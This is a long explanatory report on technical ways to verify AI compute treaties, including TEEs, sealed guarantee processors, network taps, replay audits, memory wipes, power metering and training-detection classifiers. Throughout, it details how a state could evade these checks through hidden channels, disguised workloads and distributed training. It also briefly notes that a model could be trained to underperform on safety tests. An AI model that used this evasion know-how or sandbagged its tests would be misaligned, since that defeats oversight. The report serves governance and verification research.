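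Lucid Computing, a start-up, wants to release as little information as possible. Its software runs inside a TEE, checks whether a chip is running a particular model or being used for training, and sends out only a yes or a no, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification*. A one-word answer can hardly leak a trade secret, but it gives the Verifier nothing to cross-check, so the answer's reliability depends entirely on the TEE and the software inside it. The company raised $13 million in November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026).

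A regulator would have to read reports from several makers' chips. In August, a group that included AMD and Intel proposed a common format for hardware-signed records, according to an announcement by OPAQUE (2026), the company behind the proposal. The format would help a regulator compare reports, but it would not make them harder to forge.

### When the Prover can open the machine

In 2025, academic teams with physical access to the machines defeated commercial TEEs from Intel and AMD, and some obtained keys used to sign attestation reports. Such a key is like the 7 in the toy example, because anyone who has it can falsely attest that a machine is protected. Both companies replied that they didn't design these products to withstand attacks requiring physical access.

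That limit is defensible for cloud computing. A cloud company can restrict physical access to its machines, and it would lose its customers if they found its own staff attacking them. But in verification, physical access is normal. A Prover who owns the chips can open the servers, bring in specialists and keep trying unobserved for months. Even without physical access, TEEs have a poor security record. Vandendriessche and colleagues point to a history of side-channel flaws in Intel's TEEs. These flaws leak secrets indirectly, for example through the time an operation takes.

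A break is less serious if the Prover has to repeat it on every chip. With a chip registry, the Verifier would expect a report from each registered chip, signed with that chip's own key. To hide a run on 4,000 of its 100,000 chips, Norland would have to extract 4,000 keys. If inspectors recognised a tampered chip half the time, each inspection of a randomly chosen chip would have a 2% chance of exposing Norland, and 114 inspections would have a 90% chance. But if Norland could exploit a firmware flaw on all its chips at once, or attack them without leaving a mark, the inspectors might find nothing. The same risk applies to the firmware that takes Shavit's weight snapshots.

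The 2025 attacks prove that the product versions they targeted can't be trusted against an owner who attacks them. A later version may fix the weakness, but the lack of a known attack wouldn't prove it secure. Asad and Grunseid, for instance, assumed that Nvidia's protected mode was secure and measured only its cost. A failed attack is stronger evidence of security if the testers were independent, had the same access as a Prover and would have published a success. Even then, a state could spend far more on an attack than they did.

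Lucid Computing plans a test along these lines, described in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It will fit two servers, with 16 H100s in total, with equipment to check where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. The host, a government-funded research institute, will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and both have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. The attackers will try to forge attestation reports, falsify power readings and tamper with the hardware. One of the project's targets is to estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10%.

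The 18-month project has not yet reported results. Lucid says the system won't be good enough for a treaty and can't detect undeclared chips, and that it has no solution yet for scaling from 16 chips to 100,000. Lucid's co-founder still offers trainees the research question of what someone with physical access to a machine can achieve, according to *Lucid Computing*, a page from the research training programme MATS.

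### A second processor in a sealed case

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with an auxiliary "guarantee processor", which would encrypt and sign the data leaving the chip. The proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is meant to withstand attacks by the chip's own owner, including a state. In *Part II*, the proposal's technical companion, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour putting the guarantee processor directly in the path of the data, so that the Verifier doesn't have to trust the inner workings of the AI chip.

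In Norland's declared run, each guarantee processor would count about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations over the 90 days. The 8,000 processors would exchange their counts over encrypted links, compute the total of 2.5 × 10²⁵, and release only a signed statement that it was below 10²⁶.

They could also encrypt the weights before they leave the chips, so that only approved flexHEG devices could read them. Norland then couldn't continue a half-finished run on the ordinary chips in its warehouse, though it could still train a different model there from scratch.

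Petrie and colleagues list other claims that flexHEG could verify, such as a chip's approximate location, the training techniques used, and a model's score on a safety test. They concede that a developer might train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Ruling out such training without exposing the developer's methods would be very difficult.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if someone opens it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking how a Prover has used its chips, because tampering with a large number of them would be discovered. But a state that no longer cared about being caught could still leave a treaty, open the enclosures and start a forbidden run. To enforce promises about future use, the enclosure would need to respond to tampering by wiping the secret keys and permanently disabling the chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. A false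 alarm would then destroy an expensive chip, so Petrie and Aarne require false alarms to be rare.

Ansari argues that verification should aim for tamper evidence, as the IAEA does, rather than a chip that nobody can break into. That seems right for checking past runs, which is what most of the rules considered here require.

Two other main designs meter computation on the chip. One scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use no more than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The Prover would have to defeat many blocks, but no single enclosure would protect them. The other design reuses the counters that H100s already have for operations and data traffic. It is the cheapest, but Ansari considers it the least secure against cheating, because engineers made those counters for debugging and software can reach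 them through the firmware. FlexHEG is easier to seal, but all its protection depends on one processor.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. In April 2026 Ansari reported that on-chip metering still had no working prototypes, and found no published work on how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down. Building that processor into new chips would take years, so Petrie and Aarne also suggest replacing a part that servers already have, such as the network card or the management module. However, a Prover could more easily separate an added part from the chip it is meant to monitor. Lucid's testbed is due to include prototypes of both parts and would be an early test of the retrofit approach, though the listed equipment doesn't include a sealed enclosure.

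### Trusting a rival's silicon

A sealed processor can settle a dispute between rival states only if both trust the people who made it. China would have to rely on chips that American companies design and a Taiwanese company makes. The United States would have to believe reports from chips in China, some of them designed there.

Neither could settle its doubts by examining a finished chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways to sabotage a chip between design and manufacture, and the available countermeasures, and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. The threats include a malicious component bought from another designer, altered chemical doping of the transistors, and a different piece of silicon inside the package. Cankaya and colleagues, summarising the review, note that an update cannot repair any of these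 once the chip is in use.

*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods for finding hidden malicious circuits don't work on chips bought on the open market, because the buyer can't see the design and has no trusted copy to compare them with. The paper proposes a test that needs no such copy, but the test is for ordinary microprocessors.

Such doubts became political in 2025. After American lawmakers proposed tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely, China rebuked Nvidia and remains sceptical of Western verification technology, according to Free Times. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The dispute is relevant to flexHEG, which could also provide location checks and remote control. Petrie and colleagues try to limit the danger by separating the tamper response from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger that response remotely, and by letting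 a group of states control changes to the rules. But they also suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive a firmware update about every three months. Any state able to block an update could then shut down its rival's data centres.

A version that only verifies would avoid that threat because it would sign reports but could not stop the chip. The fear of spying would remain. To address it, Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design of the guarantee processor and letting all parties monitor its manufacture. Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, concentrated on the most critical chips. They also call for neutral bodies to carry out the checks and for ways to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets.

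Both states could also choose random chips from the same production run and take them apart to compare them with the published design. If 1% of the chips had been altered and the examination always recognised an altered one, 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is doubtful, though, that examiners would always recognise subtle changes. A flaw in the published design would be in every chip, and only careful study of the design could find it. Cankaya and colleagues avoid much of the problem by arranging their network devices so that the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

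## Engineering designs that record network traffic and audit it in a sealed facility

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. A Verifier who relies on taps doesn't have to trust the data an AI chip reports about itself, and engineers can add taps to existing data centres without changing the chips. Cankaya and colleagues describe a device that taps every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes such taps in a larger system that two rival states could use to check each other.

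### Record first, audit later

In both designs, the taps hash all the traffic as it passes, without interpreting it. The Verifier keeps the hashes and the Prover keeps the data. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the Prover has to bring the corresponding data into the trusted cluster, which re-runs the work that supposedly produced it.

A tap that only hashes traffic can be very simple, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. The Verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a Prover who hides something today would have to fool future checks as well.

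Suppose Norland runs a chatbot, and the two sides have agreed on one hash for every 150 packets, the small units in which networks send data. One customer's reply takes 120 packets and the next customer's takes 70.

1. A tap copies the packets as they leave the data centre. Its first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 packets of the second.
2. The hash travels to the Verifier over a separate optical fibre. Norland receives a copy and computes the same hash from its own data, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else. Both sides note the time of arrival, because the tap could hide information in a timestamp of its own.
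3. Norland stores the packets, the prompts and the settings it used. It also keeps a manifest, which lists the work that each hash belongs to.
4. Weeks later, the Verifier picks this hash at random and sends it into the trusted cluster over a one-way link.
5. Norland supplies both prompts, both replies and the settings. Computers in the cluster hash the 150 packets again and compare the result with the recorded hash.
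6. The computers run the declared model on the prompts to see whether it gives the same replies. They then check the work against the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
7. If the computers agree, the cluster releases a short result in a format that both sides have approved, such as the hash and the word "passed".

Storing the traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 H100-generation chips could send out 200 million tokens a second. A year of that traffic would fill about 45,000 disks, which would cost roughly €22.5 million. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token travels in its own 200-byte packet and that the traffic is not compressed.

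The two sides also have to agree on how much data each hash covers. If each hash covered one token, the Verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens in advance and look up what Norland's customers were reading. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. But if one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would mean repeating a month of work.

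### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that sits just behind the point where the data centre's equipment decrypts incoming traffic. Every cable between the AI chips and the outside world must pass through the device.

Norland could hide messages in the traffic, so copying it is not enough. For example, a server opening an internet connection picks a port number, usually from about 28,000 possibilities, and that choice can carry almost 15 hidden bits. The gateway therefore overwrites such fields with random numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the gaps between them carry no message.

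If one side supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in those instead, so the two sides produce them together. Suppose Norland's device picks 0110 and the Verifier's picks 1010. Each commits to its number before seeing the other's, so neither side can steer the result. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1100.

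Optical splitters let each side check the other's processors. A simple splitter consists of two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one continues along both. It has no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. When the Verifier's processor sends out a hash, a splitter gives Norland an identical copy, so Norland would notice any extra message. The processor might still hide information in the timing or shape of the light pulses, so Norland's own device receives the hashes and sends them on as fresh pulses at regular intervals. A second splitter returns a copy of these pulses to the Verifier's processor, which checks that Norland's device hasn't changed the hashes.

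Neither side has to trust a chip that the other made or that they designed together. A sabotaged chip would do little harm in this design, because the other side would see whatever the chip sent out.

The Verifier then relies on random challenges, and 3,200 of them have about a 96% chance of exposing a Prover who falsifies 0.1% of its records, regardless of the data centre's size. If all chips are equally busy, 0.1% of the records is the output of 100 chips in a data centre with 100,000, or 1,000 chips in one with a million.

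### Training behind the gateway

These calculations assume a data centre that serves a finished model to customers. The gateway copies what enters and leaves the data centre, but not the traffic between chips, which carries the gradients during training. If Norland secretly trained a model inside, the gateway's copies could reveal it only when Norland sent out the weights or the model's output.

Because of rounding differences, a replay sometimes can't show which of two almost equally likely tokens the model should have picked, so Norland could encode a hidden message by choosing between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel carries about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 million bits a second for 200,000 chips working at full capacity. At that rate, Norland could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. An exact replay would close the channel.

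Norland could also fake hardware failures that cut off replies at chosen points. This channel carries only about 1,250 bits a day, so sending out the same model would take some 18 million years. But Norland might not need to move the model, because it could question it inside the data centre and send out the answers. A 1,000-word answer is about 48,000 bits, which would take 38 days to send through faked failures and about a thousandth of a second through the choice of tokens. The gateway is therefore much better at stopping Norland from sending out a secret model than at stopping it from sending out the model's answers.

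Taps on the cables between chips would record training more directly, but those cables carry far more data. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of its upfront cost. Taps inside it would probably have to sample the traffic at random, and operators would have to introduce them in phases. In the online discussion of the MIRI draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya suggests verifying the use of finished models first and relying on later audits of new models until training can be verified. Such audits would leave compliance with rules about training data and methods largely unchecked.

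### Guarding the building

The gateway is useless if data can leave by another route, so Cankaya adds physical security. The MIRI draft assumes the Prover is a state working with all its companies, and the Verifier is an equally capable state that wants to steal the Prover's weights, code and data. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to catch is using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. A system that can detect that should also detect unapproved models and secret training.

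Guards and sensors would constantly watch the outer perimeter, the taps' cables, who enters the building and which equipment they touch. They would also check for unusual radio or sound signals. Inspectors would examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals. Neither side would rely on a chip from outside its own country, even after inspecting it.

Some hidden signals would still leak out, for instance along the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping them below thousands of bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but leaking a 1,000-word answer would take 48 seconds.

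Cankaya therefore wants several independent checks, including memory wipes and a comparison of the work the chips could have done with the work the Prover declared. A covert adversary has to get past all of them every time, because the Verifier needs to catch it only once. However, the Prover can build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in secret until an attack works reliably.

Cankaya calls the draft's threat model under-developed and asks how much hidden computing would matter. Cankaya also questions whether a data centre's incoming traffic can explain everything that leaves it, given file transfers, remote logins and other routine activity. The cost estimate for taps holds only if total traffic is no more than about 100 times the expected traffic from customers' requests, and Cankaya lists the composition of the traffic as unknown. The draft also leaves open where the Verifier's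 own equipment would be located and how to protect the link to it.

### What the trusted cluster has to do

Using taps shifts the difficult work to the trusted cluster. The cluster has to reproduce the Prover's results and provide evidence that convinces the Verifier that the check took place and the Prover that nobody kept the data.

To make exact replay possible, Cankaya would have Norland log the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and the size of each batch. A program could then add numbers in the same order as the original chips, so the cluster wouldn't need the same chips. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, but the program is a proof of concept and hasn't been optimised for speed.

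The cluster could also use the same fast chips as Norland without trusting them. A small trusted computer would give a chip the model and the prompt but withhold the reply that Norland claims, so that a corrupted chip could not copy it. The computer would then compare the chip's answer with the claimed reply. However, Norland supplies the inputs and might hide the expected reply in them.

Cankaya proposes using at least three sets of computers from different supply chains to show the Verifier that the check took place. The Prover, the Verifier and a third party each trust a different set. All the sets receive the same data and run the same check, and no result is released until they agree. Norland's computers can't issue a false pass on their own, but they can block a result by disagreeing, so any disagreement has to lead to an investigation. The scheme fails if the computers share a flaw,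 which is a real danger if they share code.

Norland's concern is harder to address because the Verifier's computers work directly on Norland's weights and its customers' data, and even a few leaked bits could matter. Cankaya would therefore keep these computers in Norland's building, disconnected from every network. They might fill only three racks, so guards could watch them much more closely than a whole data centre. Results would leave through splitters and a re-timing device, as the hashes do.

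The Verifier could still program its computers to leak one bit at a time by returning results that disagree, for example whenever the data mentioned a certain project. Both sides would have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya leaves open how to install the computers, supply them with power and load new programs securely. Zero-knowledge proofs would make these computers unnecessary, but Cankaya treats the proofs as a fallback until they are cheaper.

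### Wiping the memory

A hidden training run has to store its weights somewhere between steps. If the Verifier could make Norland erase all the memory in a rack and reload only approved models, the hidden weights would be lost. The same procedure could clear the trusted cluster after an audit.

*Memory Wipes* describes early tests by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm. The Verifier sends the machine a short seed, from which the machine computes enough numbers to fill its memory. Each number is a hash that depends on earlier ones. The Verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.

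If Norland had kept hidden data at one of those locations, it would have to recompute the missing number. The processor in Amodo's tests can compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, but recomputing a number takes at least 65,536, so the answer would come too late. The wipe must also cover every device at once, or Norland could move the data from one disk to another.

Amodo wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and an entire attached disk. It then tested the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. It estimates from the speeds it measured that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Amodo corrected its first results because they included numbers that a cheater could have recomputed too easily.

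Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 and took about 95 minutes to fill. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Amodo is looking into writing to several disks at once and into data centres that keep their disks separate from the chips.

Amodo expects to leave less than one gigabyte unwiped, mostly for the operating system. But if each of 1,000 trays kept one gigabyte, together they could hold a trillion weights in 8-bit format.

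*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests that wipes every few minutes would probably make hidden training infeasible with current algorithms, as would a replay precise enough to cut hidden messages to below 0.01% of the channel's capacity. A wipe that takes 43 minutes is too slow to meet the first threshold. The 0.1 bits per token that Norland could hide is about 0.5% of what a token can carry, which is 50 times the second threshold if both percentages measure the same thing. The author knows of no prototype that reaches these thresholds.

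### Cheating, fault or software error

The Verifier can't tell from a failed replay alone whether Norland lied about its work, a cosmic ray flipped a digit, or the checking software malfunctioned. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. As with chip errors in re-run training, the Verifier can't excuse every mismatch or treat every one as cheating.

Suppose the Verifier checks 3,200 records a day in each of 100 data centres, and one honest record in 10,000 fails the check. An honest data centre would have at least one mismatch on 27% of days. Across all 100, the Verifier would get about 10,000 false alarms a year.

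The Verifier could cut false alarms to about 160 a year by raising an alarm only when a data centre had three mismatches on the same day. But a data centre that falsified 0.1% of its records would then set off the alarm on only 68% of days, instead of 97%. This would be acceptable against long-running violations, since the chance of escaping detection for a whole week would be about 0.03%, but less useful against a violation that lasted a single day.

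The calculation also assumes that the Verifier knows the rate of innocent failures. If that rate were one in 1,000, an honest data centre would average 3.2 mismatches a day, as many as the false records alone would cause in a dishonest one. To tell the two data centres apart, the Verifier would then need to observe them for longer and know the innocent rate precisely.

Hardware failures are another source of doubt because some could be faked. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 unexpected failures a day among 200,000 chips, based on Meta's experience training Llama 3. If failures are independent, the daily count normally varies by about 10 in either direction, so 10 faked failures wouldn't stand out on any one day. Over 30 days, 10 a day would add 300 to an expected total of 2,880. That total normally varies by only about 54, so the excess would stand out.

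Cankaya counts it as an outright failure if the Prover can't produce the data behind a hash. Norland would need backups, because if 1% of its 45,000 disks failed each year, it would lose 450 of them annually.

Cankaya wants both sides to test the system until they know its usual faults, and to agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that continues until the cause is clear. The draft doesn't say what those investigations would involve. They would require even an honest Prover to reveal more of its secrets after each false alarm.

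### What exists so far

Many of the individual parts exist, but the complete system is still a specification.

| Part | What engineers have built or tested | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products; Germany's stock exchange has used 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt | Taps that can withstand a hostile state; proof that splitters work on the fastest cables between chips |
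| Removal of hidden messages | A reprogrammed network switch at Rice University | A version built directly into hardware, with no software to attack |
| Secure Gateway Device | A software simulation that handled 39 million bits a second | The device itself; one typical data-centre link is about 2,500 times as fast |
| Exact replay | A program that imitates the rounding of a model with 4 billion weights | Enough speed for routine audits of frontier models |
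| Memory wipes | A small computer, and speed tests on an H200 server | A whole rack, including its disks, in a practical time |
| Trusted cluster | Simpler systems that check nuclear warheads without showing inspectors the measurements | A working cluster with computers from rival parties |

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps and replay on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Rounding can prevent a replayed reply from exactly matching the original, so the pilot uses DiFR, a statistical test of whether the declared model could have produced the original reply.

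In a status review cited by Lucid Computing, Amodo finds significant progress on the algorithms for replay but rates the security of the replay computers, the correct installation of taps and the physical security of the site as not on track. Nobody had begun testing replay against deliberate attacks. Lucid plans to build complete replay prototypes for such tests in its partners' research clusters.

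## Modelling and measurement of training that is never declared

Even if Norland's declared run passes every check, Norland may also have trained another model. To rule that out, the Verifier has to account for every hour on every chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their sealed processors could certify that nobody has ever trained a model above some threshold on a particular set of devices, but the certificate would not cover any other devices.

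### Accounting for chip time

Suppose that the 8,000 chips in Norland's declared run stand in a data centre with 20,000. Over 90 days, the whole data centre provides 43.2 million chip-hours, and Norland accounts for them like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Declared training run on 8,000 chips | 17.3 |
| Serving customers on 9,000 chips | 19.4 |
| Repairs and documented idle time | 2.2 |
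| Unexplained | 4.3 |

At the declared run's speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the unexplained tenth of chip time is enough for a hidden run of 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Verifier might let that pass, because it is far below the invented treaty's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. But in a data centre with a million chips, an unexplained tenth could hide a run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the unexplained remainder below half the limit, which here is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To do that, the Verifier would have to account for 98.4% of the chip time.

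Norland could also overstate how long its honest work took. If the declared run really averaged 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it needed only four-fifths of the chip-hours in the table, which would free another 3.5 million. The hidden run could then reach 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much as before. The Verifier therefore has to measure how fast the declared work can run, for example by repeating a sample of it on the same type of chip.

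### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation takes energy, and a meter on the power cable doesn't depend on Norland's chips or software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a meter would miss. It can miss work because the energy per operation varies. Multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying other numbers, and 8-bit arithmetic takes less than 16-bit.

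In a toy example, Norland declares 100 operations, each of which could legitimately use between 1.1 and 2.2 units of energy, so the Verifier has to accept any total up to 220 units. Norland does the declared work with the minimum energy, 110 units, and uses the other 110 for hidden operations that take 0.5 units each. If the chip has time, Norland can hide 220 operations, more than twice the number it declared.

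The general formula is

hidden operations ≤ [(*b* − *a*) × *C* + *E*] / *c*,

where *C* is the number of declared operations, *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest energy that each could take, and *c* is the lowest energy for a hidden operation. *E* is the uncertainty about the energy that the chip uses for everything except computing. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

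On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, a declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, and a hidden 8-bit one as little as 0.51. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations, and the chip does 8-bit ones twice as fast. This bound assumes the value most favourable to the cheater for every quantity, so a real cheater may not reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran a test in which hidden work equal to 41% of capacity was done with the same total energy as an honest run.

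Re-running the declared work to measure its energy would lower the bound to 34%, but only if the Verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method reveals. The bound falls to 7.1% if the hidden work is assumed to resemble two measured language-model calculations, and to 5.9% if the chip is also assumed never to have been cold and idle. The 5.9% figure depends heavily on these assumptions about what Norland is hiding. If it applied to Norland's 20,000 chips, a hidden run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could still escape detection, more than would fit into the unexplained time in the table.

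All these measurements come from single chips, with energy readings from the chips' own counters. Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for a data centre, where an outside meter would also record the energy used for cooling.

### Telling training from other work

Power readings may be more useful for showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Training takes more computation than running a finished model, since the backward pass alone needs about twice as much as the forward pass. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) offered researchers more than 17,000 recordings of chip activity from labelled jobs on a computing cluster. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed classification that withstands deliberate attempts to fool it as an unsolved problem.

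*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) has since reported the kind of test on disguised work that Ansari found missing. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as rendering and physics simulations, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier uses nine of the chip's built-in readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It correctly separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time, but mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 275 of Norland's 9,000 customer-serving chips at any moment.

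Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises for training and retrained the classifier to recognise them. To simulate an unfamiliar disguise, they left each of the 20 kinds out of the classifier's training data in turn and tested the classifier on it. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed by studying the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught disguises of that type only 43% to 87% of the time. Before the final retraining, some had escaped it up to 94% of the time.

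Rahman and Tajdari describe such inside knowledge as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. But Provers may gain it without theft if a regulator publishes its classifier, as Rahman and Tajdari did with theirs so that others could attack it. Every Prover would then have a copy to practise on.

The built-in readings also pass through software that the Prover controls, and there is not yet a tamper-proof way to collect them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four disguises, testing each on a classifier trained on only the other three. The classifiers caught at least 99%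 of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%, but they wrote it with this disguise in mind, so the result doesn't show how well the rule would work against a new one. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

A Verifier could also build a monitor without any examples of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a monitor only to the electric current GPUs draw during permitted work and had it flag anything else. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if that rate held for each of 20,000 chips, the Verifier would get about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The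 monitor can also miss hidden training, with no sign of a fault, if the operator was secretly training a model when the Verifier recorded the supposedly permitted work used to fit it.

A Verifier that trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it may still be able to measure signs of the chip's activity. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) found that delays in a chip's calculations and memory reveal patterns in how it is being used. These patterns are statistical signs of activity and do not show what the activity was.

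A large run lasts for months and can be checked many times, but the classifier's mistakes aren't independent, because a disguise that works once will probably work again on the next check. At a detection rate of 43%, ten checks would miss the run only 0.4% of the time if the mistakes were independent, so the true figure is probably higher. The tests also used at most eight chips at a time, and the researchers invented the disguises themselves. A state with more time and money might find better ones, or might decide that disguising the run isn't worth the loss of speed.

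### Training spread over many small sites

A classifier or meter is useful only on a chip the Verifier knows about. Norland might avoid both by spreading a run over sites too small for anyone to register. Ordinary training would be impractically slow across such sites, because chips have to exchange gradients at every step. DiLoCo, a newer family of methods, lets each site train its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites average their changes.

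Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled how far an evader could take this. In the model, each site has a home-grade internet connection of 100 megabits a second, thousands of times slower than the links in a data centre. Each site also has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, the registration threshold in the strictest treaty proposal Rahman found. The evader has about two years.

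The model converts the operations performed into the equivalent amount of training in one place by multiplying them by an efficiency factor, η. This factor combines the losses from averaging infrequently, compressing the updates, and averaging many copies that have drifted apart. A second factor, χ, applies because a small site may have room only for a small AI model, which the evader then trains on more data than is efficient.

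For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the cheapest arrangement has 34 sites with 16 chips each. The published results imply that these chips run at about 40% of their rated speed, which gives 2.75 × 10²⁵ operations in two years. Multiplying by an η of 0.37 reduces this to roughly 10²⁵. Multiplying again by a χ of 0.625 gives 6.4 × 10²⁴, so the finished model is only as good as one trained efficiently with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single data centre.

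| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Chips | Cost of hardware | η | Equivalent efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 | $1.6 million | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 | $31 million | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 | $3.8 billion | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The method threatens low limits much more than high ones. In one building, at 40% of rated speed, the 75,296 chips in the last row could do almost 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP over the same two years. Spread across sites, they achieve less than 3% of that, probably because the model no longer fits at one site and the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

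The evidence is also better for the low limits. The largest real run of this type that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the target in the first row and 1/200 of the target in the last. The experiments behind the main efficiency factors used no more than 16 copies of a model. Rahman concedes that the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP are very uncertain, and that three assumptions favour the evader: enough good training data, willingness to wait for years, and sites that all finish each round on time.

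Rahman thinks an evader with only six months could still break the limits. By the model's arithmetic, however, the 34 sites would complete only about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take at least four times as many sites, and probably more, because efficiency falls as sites are added.

Internet traffic would reveal little, because it is encrypted and can fit within an ordinary household connection. Rahman expects more evidence from people and purchases, because thousands of sites need installers and maintenance staff, any of whom might report the project, and buying the chips leaves a trail of payments. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies but not against states, and a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately so against states. Registering clusters by their memory as well as their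 speed would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ FLOP by roughly half. Shavit's random inspections would also work on scattered chips, but only if the registry included small clusters.

### Chips that nobody has registered

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could find owners for many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI's data doesn't trace to a named company. That would leave about a million, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This figure isn't an estimate of smuggling, and neither is ChinaTalk's total for China, because it also includes remote access.

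Rahman notes that engineers can't add location checks or operating licences to chips without suitable firmware, so many of the chips already in use would escape such controls for the rest of their working lives. Newer distributed training methods can combine different types of chip, which would let an evader add old, unregistered chips to a registered cluster.

If the chips aren't on a list, the Verifier has to look for the building that houses them. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At about 1 megawatt, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's.

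The table below combines Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment with the speed of Norland's declared run to show what each size of facility could train.

| H100-equivalents | How visible the facility is | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 3 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
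| 10,000 | Mostly detectable if nobody conceals it | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal, but not impossible | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

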